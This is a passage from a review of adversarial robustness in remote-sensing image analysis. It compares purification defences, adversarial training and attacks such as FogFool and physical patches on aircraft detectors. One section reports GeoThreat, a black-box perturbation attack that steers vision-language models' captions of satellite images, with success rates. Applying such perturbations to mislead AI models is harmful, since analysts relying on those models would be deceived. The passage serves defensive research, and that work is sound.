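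with averages over pixels and features. Here $\phi$ stands for the intermediate features of a fixed ResNet18 and $p$ for its class probabilities. The cleaned image therefore has to look like the original and also produce similar features and a similar prediction.

The last two terms distinguish TGDN from an ordinary denoiser. HiNet, a general image-restoration network with the same architecture, was trained on the same attacked images without those terms. On the AID part of UAE-RS, ResNet101's accuracy was 11.6% without a defence, 24.3% with JPEG compression, 45.0% with HiNet and 66.9% with TGDN. The images from the different denoisers look the same to a person, so looking clean is poor evidence that the perturbation is gone.

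With TGDN, the fifteen networks that had not served as the surrogate reached between 60% and 79% accuracy on the stored UC Merced images and between 50% and 67% on the AID images. ResNet18, the surrogate for which the attacker had tailored the perturbations, reached only 9.9% and 24.2%, even though a ResNet18 had also guided TGDN's training.

Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*, replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Their system, UAD-RS, needs no adversarial examples to train this model, only clean images from the dataset. To purify an attacked image $x'$, it first adds noise $\eta$,

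$$x_m = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_m}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_m}\,\eta,$$

and then removes it again in $m$ denoising steps. The factor $\bar\alpha_m$ shrinks as $m$ grows. The noise drowns the perturbation, and the model fills in what a clean scene would probably look like. With too little noise the perturbation survives, and with too much the roofs and cars disappear along with it.

UAD-RS sets the noise level $m$ by purifying 100 attacked images at twelve levels, from 10 to 120 steps, and selecting the one at which their features in the classifier best match those of clean training images. This requires 100 images that carry the attack in question, which a defender facing a new attacker would not have, although Yu and colleagues present the method as needing no prior knowledge of the attack.

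### The three defences side by side

Yu and colleagues tested all three on the same networks and attacks. The table shows accuracy under FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and Mixcut.

| Network and defence | UC Merced: FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | Mixcut | AID: FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | Mixcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, none | 33.9% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 15.3% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| ResNet-18, PSGAN | 84.1% | 40.2% | 33.1% | 80.5% | 60.9% | 33.2% |
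| ResNet-18, TGDN | 71.1% | 64.1% | 50.4% | 32.1% | 28.7% | 19.8% |
| ResNet-18, UAD-RS | 78.0% | 66.9% | 54.2% | 66.5% | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| DenseNet-121, none | 56.7% | 1.1% | 3.1% | 46.1% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| DenseNet-121, PSGAN | 87.9% | 30.5% | 6.7% | 83.1% | 58.0% | 18.5% |
| DenseNet-121, TGDN | 77.8% | 62.6% | 29.6% | 42.0% | 33.9% | 14.5% |
| DenseNet-121, UAD-RS | 81.7% | 68.2% | 40.5% | 75.0% | 59.1% | 31.5% |

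Without an attack, both networks classify 94% to 96% of the images correctly. No defence is best against every attack. UAD-RS scores highest against Mixcut in all four cases, but still at least 42 points below clean accuracy. PSGAN scores highest in all four against FGSM, the weakest of the three attacks. TGDN does much worse on AID than on UC Merced.

Scores for the same defence are not interchangeable across papers. On AID images attacked with Mixcut, DenseNet121 with TGDN reaches 58.2% accuracy in the paper that introduced TGDN but 14.5% in the later comparison. One possible reason is that the later test used images computed on DenseNet121 itself. An undefended accuracy of 0.02% would fit this, because Xu and Ghamisi measured a 99.98% success rate when DenseNet121 was both surrogate and target. For ResNet18 on UC Merced, the later score is higher, at 50.4% compared with 9.9%. Yu and colleagues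 also tested RegNetX-400MF, but they list the same seven undefended scores for it on both datasets, which looks like a copying error.

The "universal" in UAD-RS refers to the types of attack it defends against, not the types of image. When Yu and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on UC Merced to purify AID images, ResNet-18's accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack dropped from 57.3% to 38.6%. An operator would therefore have to train a new diffusion model for each kind of imagery. Purification is also slow because every image passes through the network many times.

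A purifier outputs an ordinary image, so in principle a detector could use it as easily as a classifier could. The closest evidence comes from segmentation, and it is mixed. On Vaihingen, UAD-RS raised the share of pixels that the network PSPNet labelled correctly under the Mixup attack from 48.2% to 72.2%. On satellite images of Zurich, it lowered that share from 54.9% to 53.1%. Yu and colleagues note that very bright pixels, which are common in the Zurich images, lead to uneven denoising. Lost detail may also contribute, because a smeared edge makes a segmentation network mislabel some pixels but may not change a classifier's scene label.

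Neither the TGDN nor the UAD-RS paper reports accuracy on clean images that have passed through the purifier. Almost every image in normal use is clean, so this figure would largely determine how much the defence lowers accuracy in practice.

### Purification of pixels and features

*Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026), from Northwestern Polytechnical University, is the newest of these defences. It cleans the image and then the classifier's features, because a small remnant of the perturbation can grow as it passes through the network. It cleans the image with a diffusion model with adaptive frequency filters, which dampens the fine, high-frequency detail where adversarial noise tends to dominate.

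The second stage works on early features. It measures how far each image's features depart from a statistical model of their usual distribution. It then switches feature channels off at random, more often when the image looks abnormal and when the channel is known to be vulnerable. This suits it to defending against attacks like Mixcut, which target these early features.

*IEEE Transactions on Geoscience and Remote Sensing* accepted the article in 2026. According to its abstract, the method improves robustness on UC Merced and AID across several networks and attack types, and balances clean and robust accuracy well. The abstract gives no figures, so it doesn't show how much the second stage adds to diffusion alone.

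### An attacker who knows about the purifier

Every image in UAE-RS was final before any of these defences existed. Let $P$ be the purifier and $\delta_0$ the perturbation stored in the file. A test on UAE-RS measures how often the classifier labels $P(x+\delta_0)$ correctly. An adaptive attacker would solve a different problem:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(\theta,\,P(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

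If the budget $\epsilon$ is large enough to allow $\delta_0$, the attacker can always use the stored perturbation and will usually find a better one. Accuracy on the stored images is therefore an upper limit on accuracy against the best attack of that size, and the true value could be anywhere below it. A poor score on UAE-RS is conclusive, since the defence failed against an attack that was not designed to beat it, but a good score does not show how well the defence would hold up against an adaptive attack.

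None of the published results for these four defences closes that gap. Xu and colleagues tested TGDN only on the stored images. Yu and colleagues tested UAD-RS on five attacks computed against the bare classifiers and on Mixcut and Mixup images from UAE-RS. The first five attacks are white-box for the classifier, but none of the seven takes the purifier into account. The abstract of *Perturbation-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks* reports tests against "known and unknown attacks". An attack can be unknown to the defender without being adapted to the defence, and neither this abstract nor the one on dual-domain purification mentions an adaptive attack.

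The omission is easiest to fix for TGDN. Its purifier is an ordinary network without randomness, so PGD can pass gradients through the purifier and classifier together. UAD-RS is harder to attack because it adds fresh noise on every run and may take up to 120 denoising steps. A tester can average the gradient over several runs, which takes more computing time, or use an attack that needs no gradients. The extra computing time may deter some attackers, but it does not by itself make UAD-RS robust.

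Xu and colleagues object to adversarial training because an attacker can generate new examples against the trained model. The same objection applies to a trained purifier, but they did not test for it. The weak result for ResNet18 hints that a purifier might do poorly in such a test, because the perturbation in that case was tailored to the classifier, though not to the purifier.

The stored images give useful evidence of how well a defence works against a weaker attacker, who knows neither the network nor the defence and relies on transfer. They also let two groups compare defences on identical inputs. But the scene images were all made with one surrogate network and one attack method at one strength. Developers can also tune a defence on the public files, deliberately or by trying many variants, and a classifier trained on a different random half of UC Merced or AID may have been trained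 on the clean originals of the test images.

### Fog that survives smoothing

Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced a newer attack, FogFool, in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*. It hides the perturbation in artificial fog, which tests the assumption that adversarial changes look like fine noise. FogFool generates a cloudy pattern from Perlin noise, a standard way of drawing smoke and clouds in computer graphics. It then adjusts this in 20 gradient steps, smoothing it after each one so that it still looks like fog.

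The final image is 60% fog layer and 40% original, a change far larger than any usual pixel budget allows. But much of that change is plain fog, which does little harm on its own. Most of the eight networks kept over 90% of their clean accuracy in unoptimized fog of the same density. Ignoring the smoothing, the optimization can shift a pixel value by at most about 10/255.

With the optimized pattern, the attack fooled the eight networks on an average of 96.8% of UC Merced images and 99.96% of NWPU-RESISC45 images, close to PGD's results. Zhuang and colleagues then computed fog using three networks and tested it on five others. It fooled them on 83.7% of NWPU-RESISC45 images, compared with 76.3% for the best competing attack. On UC Merced, the rates were 51.6% and 50.6%.

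Zhuang and colleagues attribute this transfer to features that the networks share. Unlike Xu and Ghamisi, they measured this similarity, by comparing how attacks shift the deep features of the surrogate and target networks. Averaged over the targets, the shifts were most similar for FogFool. But for AlexNet and VGG16 on NWPU-RESISC45, a competing attack produced more similar shifts than FogFool and fooled both networks much less often, so shared features are at most part of the explanation.

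Smoothing defends poorly against FogFool's fog-like perturbations. Total variation minimization rebuilds an image from a random half of its pixels while suppressing fine variation. On UC Merced, it cut PGD's success rate against DenseNet121 to 23.8%, but FogFool's success rate was 68.3%. The gap between attacks was smaller with JPEG compression, which left FogFool at 30.1% and AutoAttack at 28.1% against ResNet50.

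Zhuang and colleagues did not try the purifiers described above on the fog. TGDN was trained to remove ordinary gradient noise, and the dual-domain method filters high frequencies, so neither seems well suited to removing a broad, smooth pattern. Diffusion could also have trouble, since moderate noise hides fine detail much sooner than large-scale brightness. A short experiment could check these predictions. Like the adversarial clouds in earlier papers, the fog exists only in the image file.

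### Models that describe overhead images in words

Some analysts now use vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in sentences, to answer questions about satellite images. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) attacked such models in *GeoThreat* without access to their weights. The attack picks a target image, for example of a different land-cover type, and changes the original by at most 16/255 until several surrogate image encoders, which stand in for the attacked models, give the two images similar features. The surrogates are five versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

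An attack on captioning counted as successful if a language model rated the new caption as similar enough to the attacked model's caption for the target image. The table gives success rates for 500 image pairs from UC Merced and SIRI-WHU, another land-use dataset, with each serving once as the source.

| Model | Type | UC Merced to SIRI-WHU | SIRI-WHU to UC Merced |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | general, open | 88.0% | 88.0% |
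| LLaVA-1.5-7B | general, open | 73.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | general, open | 78.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | general, commercial | 50.0% | 70.6% |
| GeoChat | remote sensing | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| TEOChat | remote sensing | 70.8% | 72.6% |

The two models made for remote sensing were only slightly harder to steer than most of the general ones, and easier to steer than GPT-5-mini. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

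The choice of surrogates also affected the results. AttackVLM, an older attack that Fu and colleagues ran for comparison, reached between 2% and 25% on the UC Merced images with one CLIP encoder as the surrogate, depending on the encoder and the target model, and between 9% and 42% with all five.

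## Land-use classifiers trained on adversarial examples

Unlike purification, adversarial training adds no step before the deployed network, which runs as fast as an ordinary one. Yonghao Xu, Bo Du and Liangpei Zhang were the first to try it on land-use scenes, in a 2020 paper that also presented their targeted and untargeted attacks. According to the survey by Xu and colleagues, the trained networks resisted adversarial examples much better than ordinary ones, and two other groups reached similar conclusions with similar methods. The survey does not quantify the gain, and the tests used only the FGSM attack.

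### Passing a one-step test

Because FGSM jumps straight to the edge of the budget, a network trained on FGSM images only has to lower its loss at that one end point. It can do so by bending the loss surface, so that the loss rises at first and falls again before the edge of the budget. Suppose that the loss along the FGSM direction changes by

$$\Delta(t) = t - 0.15\,t^2,$$

where $t$ is the size of the change in brightness steps and the budget is 8. FGSM goes straight to $t=8$, where $\Delta=-1.6$, so the attack has actually made the loss smaller. PGD with a step size of 2 reaches $\Delta=1.4$ after one step and 1.6 after two. If the label changes once the loss has risen by 1, the network passes the FGSM test and fails the PGD test. Researchers call the extreme form of this catastrophic overfitting: during one-step training, accuracy under FGSM stays high while accuracy under PGD collapses.

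Robustness to PGD predicts robustness to other attacks better than robustness to FGSM does. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (2018) describes PGD as universal among gradient-based attacks, meaning that a network robust to PGD should also withstand the others. PGD-trained networks also resisted a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. There is no such expectation for FGSM, whose main advantage is speed. The researchers who first scaled adversarial training to ImageNet used a one-step attack for that reason.

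Land-use datasets are small, so speed is a weak reason to skip PGD when testing on them. With 30% of UC Merced held out, PGD-10 on the 630 test images takes 6,300 gradient computations, which one graphics processor can finish in minutes. The networks of Xu, Du and Zhang may well have passed such a test, but an FGSM score isn't enough to tell whether they would have.

### Three ways of training on three small datasets

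Li, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Learning Based on Deep Mutual Information for Scene Classification*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of adversarial training. They compared three training methods on UC Merced, SIRI-WHU (2,400 images in 12 classes) and RSSCN7 (2,800 images in seven classes). Standard training used only clean images. Adversarial training added attacked images with a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255. Their own method, MIDANet, trains a small network to produce similar features for clean and attacked images.

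| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced | standard | 82.8% | 72.7% |
| UC Merced | adversarial | 76.1% | 75.0% |
| UC Merced | MIDANet | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| SIRI-WHU | standard | 86.9% | 63.1% |
| SIRI-WHU | adversarial | – | 77.5% |
| SIRI-WHU | MIDANet | 86.1% | 85.4% |
| RSSCN7 | standard | above 86.2% | 74.3% |
| RSSCN7 | adversarial | 79.8% | 75.4% |
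| RSSCN7 | MIDANet | 86.2% | 83.6% |

Some of these figures are derived from the differences between methods that Li and colleagues report. The attacks were FGSM and PGD, and the robust accuracies appear to be for the perturbation budget used in training, 0.03.

On UC Merced, adversarial training gained 2.3 points of robust accuracy and lost 6.7 points of clean accuracy. That is a poor exchange unless attacks are very common. If a share $q$ of all incoming images is adversarial, the adversarially trained network makes fewer mistakes overall only when

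$$2.3\,q > 6.7\,(1-q),$$

which requires about three quarters of the images to be adversarial. For MIDANet the threshold is about 20%. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, and an operator who fears one particular deception might accept a worse exchange. The gain itself is also small. If the test set was the 30% of UC Merced left out of training, 2.3 points is about 14 images.

Adversarial training helped more on SIRI-WHU, where it raised robust accuracy by 14.4 percentage points. But robust accuracy varied widely by class. It was at or near 100% for farmland, ponds and residential areas, 71.7% for overpasses and 39.3% for grassland.

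### How MIDANet aligns clean and attacked images

MIDANet uses a method from domain adaptation, which adapts a network trained on one kind of image to another kind without new labels. Clean images are the labelled source domain, and attacked images are the unlabelled target domain. An encoder with four convolutional layers turns each image into features. A second network, the discriminator, learns to classify the image as clean or attacked from those features, while the encoder learns to produce features that make this impossible. Li and colleagues call this "domain adversarial training", where "adversarial" refers to the opposing objectives of the two networks, not to the attack on the image.

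An encoder could win the contest by throwing away most of what is in the image. Li and colleagues therefore also reward it for keeping information, which they measure with mutual information. For an image $X$ and its features $Z$, this is

$$I(X;Z)=\sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\,\log\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}.$$

It is zero when the features reveal nothing about the image, and it grows as they reveal more. Computing it exactly is impractical for images, so two further small networks estimate a lower bound, one from local features in the first layer and one from global features in the fourth. The total loss is

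$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}+\mathcal{L}_{P}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{D},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}$ falls as mutual information rises, $\mathcal{L}_P$ is the ordinary cross-entropy on clean images, and $\mathcal{L}_D$ comes from the discriminator.

Removing the mutual-information term on RSSCN7 lowered clean accuracy from 86.2% to 82.7% and robust accuracy from 83.6% to 80.8%. Both values are still above those for plain adversarial training, so most of the advantage in robust accuracy comes from the alignment. Raising the weight $\gamma$, which balances clean and robust accuracy, from 0.2 to 0.8 increased robust accuracy from 81.3% to 83.7% but lowered clean accuracy, so MIDANet reduces the trade-off without removing it.

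Li and colleagues also cite the advantage of not needing labelled adversarial images, which they describe as costly to obtain. But an attacked copy of a labelled image keeps the original's label, so their method saves labelling work only when the original images are also unlabelled.

### Signs of a weak attack

The undefended network in this comparison kept a surprisingly high 72.7% accuracy on UC Merced. In Yu and colleagues' comparison of purifiers, FGSM reduced an undefended ResNet-18 to 33.9% accuracy on the same dataset, and the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced it to zero. The networks and settings differ, but if an ordinary network loses only ten points at a perturbation of nearly 8/255, the attack was probably not strong.

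The PGD attack may also have been weak. Li and colleagues set the "iteration step" to 1. If this is the number of steps, their PGD is a one-step attack, much like FGSM. If it is the step size, they do not report the number of steps. On SIRI-WHU, accuracy also fell more gradually under PGD than under FGSM as the perturbation budget grew. A properly tuned PGD attack can search the same set of perturbations more thoroughly than FGSM, so it should reduce accuracy at least as much.

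Two other choices may have raised the networks' robust accuracy. Li and colleagues treat the adversarial images as a separate dataset with its own distribution, and they do not describe recomputing the test images against each trained network. If they used one fixed set, MIDANet was tested on perturbations computed for another network, and its robust accuracy is a black-box result. They also ran each classifier at six image sizes, from half to 1.75 times the original. Resizing blurs fine noise, so an attacker who knew about it would have computed the gradient through all six sizes. The robust accuracies in the table are best read as upper limits.

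Accuracy at one perturbation budget also gives little assurance of accuracy at a larger one. In an example from Li and colleagues on RSSCN7, a classifier is right on 85% of attacked images at a budget of 0.03 and on 51% at 0.06. MIDANet's own accuracy on that dataset under FGSM fell from 85.1% at 0.01 to 26.7% at 0.30, where the perturbation is plainly visible. Over the same range, the entropy of the images, a measure of how widely their grey values spread, rose from 6.503 to 7.237, and Li and colleagues link higher entropy to lower accuracy. But random noise of the same strength would also spread the grey values and usually does much less harm, so entropy doesn't explain the errors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that MIDANet's resistance to more sophisticated attacks is uncertain, and that their datasets are small and not very diverse.

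### Similar classes and the loss of clean accuracy

Xu and colleagues list a significant drop in accuracy on clean test data as a general drawback of adversarial training, along with its need for labels. This drop is a risk with land-use datasets because many of their classes look alike.

UC Merced, for example, has separate classes for dense and medium residential areas. Suppose that a network tells them apart partly by a fine roof texture, which it measures as a weighted sum of pixel values, $h(x)=w\cdot x$. On average, $h$ is $+m$ for one class and $-m$ for the other. Within a budget of $\epsilon$ per pixel value, an attacker can shift this sum by up to

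$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} w\cdot\delta=\epsilon\sum_k |w_k|.$$

If that is more than $m$, the attacker can make this feature in a typical dense residential image look like medium residential. Adversarial training then makes the network rely less on the feature, so the network also loses the feature's help on clean images. A forest and an airplane differ in so many coarse ways that the network can tell them apart without any one fine texture.

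*Directional Adversarial Training for Cost Sensitive Deep Learning Classification Applications* (2019) found this pattern outside remote sensing, on standard datasets of small photographs. PGD training reduced clean accuracy more for classes that looked more alike, and unequal class sizes made the drop larger. Huang and Hu list UC Merced and NWPU-RESISC45 as balanced and AID and EuroSAT as imbalanced, so the drop could be larger on AID and EuroSAT, though none of the available figures test this. Adversarially trained networks also tend to be less confident, so a system that sends doubtful images to an analyst would send more of them, including clean ones.

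Similar classes also cause problems for a stricter kind of defence. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) tests a GloRo Net on EuroSAT. This type of network either returns a label with a proof that no perturbation within a set distance can change it, or rejects the image. It rejected 39% of the highway images in the test set, more than the average for all classes. Many of these images show a road that runs through farmland, crosses a river or passes buildings, so several labels fit almost equally well. The paper then weakens the guarantee, roughly to a proof that the answer stays within a set of related classes. This raised the share of images that the network classified correctly and with this guarantee. Whether the weaker guarantee is enough depends on the user, since someone mapping farmland may not mind confusing annual and permanent crops.

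### Greater distance between classes

*Reconstruction-Assisted and Distance-Optimized Adversarial Training* (RDAT, 2023) addresses the similarity between land-use classes during training. Its distance-optimized part pushes the features of different classes further apart and gives more weight to what the network has not yet learned well.

The reasoning is easiest to see for a classifier that picks the class whose centre is closest in feature space. Let $d_y$ be the distance from an image's features to the centre of the correct class, $d_j$ the distance to the nearest wrong one, and $r$ the furthest that the attacker can move the features. The label is safe if

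$$d_y + r < d_j - r.$$

Pushing the classes apart increases $d_j$. This fits the finding by Chen's group that wrong labels tend to come from neighbouring classes. However, a distance term helps only if $r$ grows more slowly than the gap between the classes. For example, multiplying every feature by ten makes the classes ten times as far apart, but it also lets the same perturbation move the features ten times as far.

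The reconstruction-assisted part is a second network that removes perturbations from adversarial images to give the classifier better training images. Its Swin Transformer blocks relate distant parts of the image to each other, and its convolutions pick up local detail, using several sizes because objects on the ground range from cars to airports. PSGAN also trains a classifier on imperfectly cleaned images.

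According to its abstract, RDAT resists several attacks on UC Merced and AID and does better than other defences. The abstract gives no accuracies, perturbation budgets or step counts, so it does not show how much each part of the method contributes or how much the method lowers clean accuracy.

RDAT is also meant to address a shortage of labelled images, which makes networks overfit. An adversarially trained network that overfits may resist attacks on its training images but not on new ones. *On Adversarial Robust Generalization of DNNs for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. It is a particular risk on UC Merced, where a 70% split leaves only 70 training images per class.

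### Adversarial training without labels

Satellites produce far more images than people can label. Ordinary adversarial training can't use the unlabelled ones, because its attack increases the loss for the correct label. Self-supervised versions attack the features instead. In general form, they look for

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; d\big(g(x+\delta),\,g'(x)\big),$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are two networks that extract features and $d$ measures how far apart the results are. The attack makes an image's features as different as possible from those of its clean version, and training then pulls the two back together.

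A network can satisfy this training goal by giving every image the same features, which would be stable under any attack but useless for classification. Some self-supervised methods prevent this with negative samples, which are other images whose features the network has to keep distinct. *Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification by Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning* avoids negative samples by using two networks, an online model and a target model. In designs of this kind, the target is usually a slowly updated copy of the online network, which makes the collapse to identical features less likely.

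The method first trains both models to extract features, then generates two kinds of adversarial example for each image. Finally, it repeatedly compares clean images with their perturbed versions and adjusts the features to match. The abstract reports higher robust accuracy in preliminary results on a scene dataset but gives no figures.

*Self-supervised Contrastive Learning for Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* also uses paired networks. It takes a randomly altered version of an image, for example one that is cropped or recoloured, and an adversarial version of the same image, and makes their features similar at several layers. This gives a perturbation less chance to grow as it passes through the network.

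Both methods produce a pre-trained network that must still learn the land-use classes from labelled images. If this second stage uses only clean images, the network may lose some of its robustness. The contrastive method can therefore be combined with ordinary adversarial training, so that both stages include adversarial examples. The contrastive method was tested on two scene datasets, but the abstract again gives no figures.

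Robust pre-training on a very large collection of overhead images seems to be missing from this literature. *REOBench* (2025) describes earlier robustness research in remote sensing as limited to single-task models, and describes itself as the first to investigate foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained for many tasks. Huang and Hu list two suitable datasets, MEET, with over 1.03 million labelled scenes, and RS5M, with five million images paired with text. Computation is one obstacle, since a single pass over MEET with five PGD steps per image takes about 6.2 million gradient computations instead of one million.

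### AutoAttack and the missing baseline

Researchers in hyperspectral classification, a neighbouring field, already use a tougher set of tests. Their classifiers usually label single pixels in images with hundreds of narrow colour bands. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) trained such classifiers with five PGD steps at a budget of 8/255. It tested them on four datasets at the same budget, using FGSM, PGD-10, PGD-50, the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack. The paper reports a step size of 2/255 for all the PGD attacks, so another group could repeat the test.

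The study also trained networks with one FGSM step per image for comparison. Testing those networks with PGD-50 would reveal any catastrophic overfitting. Repeating the comparison on AID or NWPU-RESISC45 would answer the question that the 2020 experiment left open. AutoAttack can be used on such images, since Mei and colleagues ran it on AID classifiers in their benchmark. Some of the newest work on NWPU-RESISC45 studies purification instead, including *Improving adversarial robustness in remote sensing scene classification via non-local feature decoupling* (2026).

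The available evidence supports the claim that adversarially trained land-use classifiers are more resistant to FGSM. The only comparison with figures reports gains of about one to 14 points. Resistance to a strong multi-step attack is plausible but unproven. Patches and the fog used by Zhuang and colleagues fall outside the perturbation budget used in training.

### Training against attacks that nobody expects

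Although Xu and colleagues describe most remote-sensing tasks as highly safety-critical, some researchers doubt that land-use mapping needs this defence. Chan-Hon-Tong, Lenczner and Plyer (2021) argue in *Demotivate Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing* that most applications, such as land-cover mapping, are neither safety-critical nor real-time, and that a physical attack would require very large changes on the ground. The defence might still be worthwhile if it made networks better at handling ordinary difficulties, such as recognizing roofs in a city they had never seen.

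They tested this with building segmentation, in which a network marks every pixel that belongs to a building. They scored the results by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap measure behind AP50, applied here to building pixels. They trained one network normally on AIRS, a dataset of aerial images with marked roofs. They retrained a second on FGSM images with a budget of only 2/255, and gave a third extra training images from two other datasets. All images were in greyscale because the datasets have different colour bands. They then tested all three networks on AIRS and on ISPRS images of Vaihingen, which none of the networks had trained on.

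| Test images | Normal training | Adversarial training | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRS, clean | 74 | 72 | 85 |
| AIRS, attacked | 63 | 68 | 77 |
| ISPRS, clean | 58 | 62 | 80 |
| ISPRS, attacked | 44 | 54 | 69 |

Under attack, the normally trained network lost 12.5 points of IoU on average, and the adversarially trained one lost 6. On clean images from the new region, the adversarially trained network scored four points higher than the normal one. Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues do not count this as real progress, because the adversarially trained network's score still fell from 72 to 62 between the two regions. Extra data raised the score in the new region by 22 points, matching a network trained on ISPRS itself.

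The paper concludes that robustness to attacks and robustness to a change of place are uncorrelated. Its table supports a slightly different reading. The network with extra data lost more points under attack than the adversarially trained one, about ten on average, but it still scored better on attacked images, by 9 points on AIRS and 15 on ISPRS, because it started from a much higher level. An operator choosing between more labelled images and adversarial training would do better with the images, even against this attack. That may change with a stronger attack, since a single FGSM step at 2/255 is a mild test.

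The study also includes object detectors, making it an early link between the two tasks. Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues used SSD, a detector that predicts all its boxes in one pass, with either a VGG or a ResNet backbone. Adversarial retraining would have taken too much computing time, so they added a loss term that penalises sharp changes in the backbone's features when the pixels change slightly. They counted a detection as correct if its centre lay within 1.5 m of a true object's centre. The score, given here as a percentage, was the geometric mean of precision and recall.

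| Backbone and training | VEDAI, clean | VEDAI, attacked | DFC, clean | DFC, attacked | ISPRS, clean | ISPRS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, normal | 53 | 30 | 66 | 51 | 78 | 66 |
| VGG, penalty | 53 | 36 | 65 | 57 | 80 | 74 |
| VGG, extra data | 62 | 31 | 71 | 49 | 85 | 64 |
| ResNet, normal | 39 | 22 | 60 | 24 | 80 | 50 |
| ResNet, penalty | 43 | 20 | 49 | 29 | 81 | 69 |
| ResNet, extra data | 57 | 21 | 65 | 26 | 82 | 52 |

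Extra data hardly helped the detectors under attack, in contrast to the segmentation results. The penalty helped in five of six cases, by 5 to 19 points. Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues write that it had no effect on clean images. This is true for most of the table, but the ResNet detector lost 11 points on clean DFC images.

For both backbones, the penalty helped most on ISPRS, where the objects are about 64 pixels across. On VEDAI, where they are about 32 pixels across, the VGG detector gained six points and the ResNet detector lost two. The datasets also differ in other ways, so a fair test of object size would shrink the ISPRS images to half their resolution, retrain the detectors and attack them again.

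## One benchmark that attacks both classifiers and detectors

Mei and colleagues tested scene classifiers and detectors in one benchmark, which is the closest the literature comes to comparing the two tasks on overhead images. Chan-Hon-Tong's group compared detectors with segmentation networks instead. Mei and colleagues attacked 23 classifiers with faint changes to the whole image and 20 detectors with visible patches. They describe all 43 models only as trained on AID or DOTA and mention no adversarial training or purifier, so the results apply to undefended models.

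### Classifiers on AID

The benchmark trained its classifiers on half of AID's 10,000 images and tested them on the other half. They range from small networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet to ResNet-152. Four are transformers (two versions each of ViT and Swin), and the rest are convolutional. The attacks were FGSM at three strengths, PGD with ten steps, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack and MI-FGSM, a multi-step FGSM with momentum.

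White-box AutoAttack reduced every classifier's accuracy to below 0.05%, or at most two correct images out of 5,000. Random guessing would get about 167 right. This partly provides the baseline that the early attack studies lacked, since it indicates that an ordinarily trained AID classifier keeps almost no accuracy under a strong attack. If a defended network kept 40% accuracy under the same attack, nearly all of that would be due to the defence. But Mei and colleagues do not give the perturbation budget in pixel steps, so another group can't be sure of running the same attack.

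The other attacks left enough accuracy to rank the networks. The table shows the white-box rank of five classifiers, with a dash for any rank outside the top five.

| Classifier | Clean | FGSM, small | FGSM, medium | FGSM, large | PGD-10 | MI-FGSM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1 | – | 3 | 3 | – | – | 4 |
| DenseNet-169 | 2 | – | – | – | 4 | 4 | – |
| Swin-T | 3 | 5 | – | – | – | – | – |
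| ResNeXt-50 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ViT-B/16 | – | 1 | – | – | – | – | 2 |

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to these ranks. ResNeXt-50 is not among the five best networks on clean images, yet it ranks first under four of the six attacks. The order also depends on the strength of the attack. ViT-B/16 ranks first under the smallest FGSM perturbation but drops out of the top five at medium strength. Most classifiers still classified more than half of their test images correctly under the smallest perturbation, but their accuracy fell below 30% as the perturbation grew.

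Mei and colleagues conclude that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, particularly black-box attacks. In the white-box rankings, this holds only for Carlini-Wagner and the smallest FGSM perturbation. No transformer is in the top five under PGD-10 or MI-FGSM. The black-box advantage may be partly due to the choice of surrogates, because 19 of the 23 networks are convolutional and perturbations transfer poorly between the two families.

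The paper also calls MI-FGSM the strongest attack, ahead of AutoAttack. AutoAttack left almost no room for improvement in the white-box tests, so the claim probably rests on the black-box tests, where momentum helps a perturbation transfer. The network rankings are of limited use to a defender because AutoAttack completely broke the networks being ranked. A network may rank well under PGD-10 only because ten steps were too few to find the perturbation that works.

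### Detectors and model aircraft

The detectors were trained on DOTA images cut into tiles of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. They include one-pass detectors, such as SSD and the YOLO family, and two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, which first propose regions and then classify them. One detector uses a Swin Transformer as its backbone.

The oldest of the four patch attacks, from Thys and colleagues, was designed to hide people from surveillance cameras. A newer attack, APPA, puts a patch either on the aircraft or beside it. The contextual background attack (CBA) fills the ground around the aircraft with a pattern and leaves the aircraft uncovered. Mei's own group developed APPA and CBA, and some of the detector results come from the group's earlier papers.

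For the physical test, the group printed the patches and used 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale, which makes a 40 m airliner 10 cm long. The score is the detector's average confidence over the 18 aircraft, with anything below 0.2 counted as a miss. Misses seem to enter the average as zeros, because the smallest score above zero is 0.011, which is what one detection at 0.2 and 17 zeros would give. The table shows the results of white-box attacks on four of the detectors.

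| Detector | No patch | Thys | APPA, on aircraft | APPA, beside aircraft | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.996 | 0.179 | 0.246 | 0.929 | 0 |
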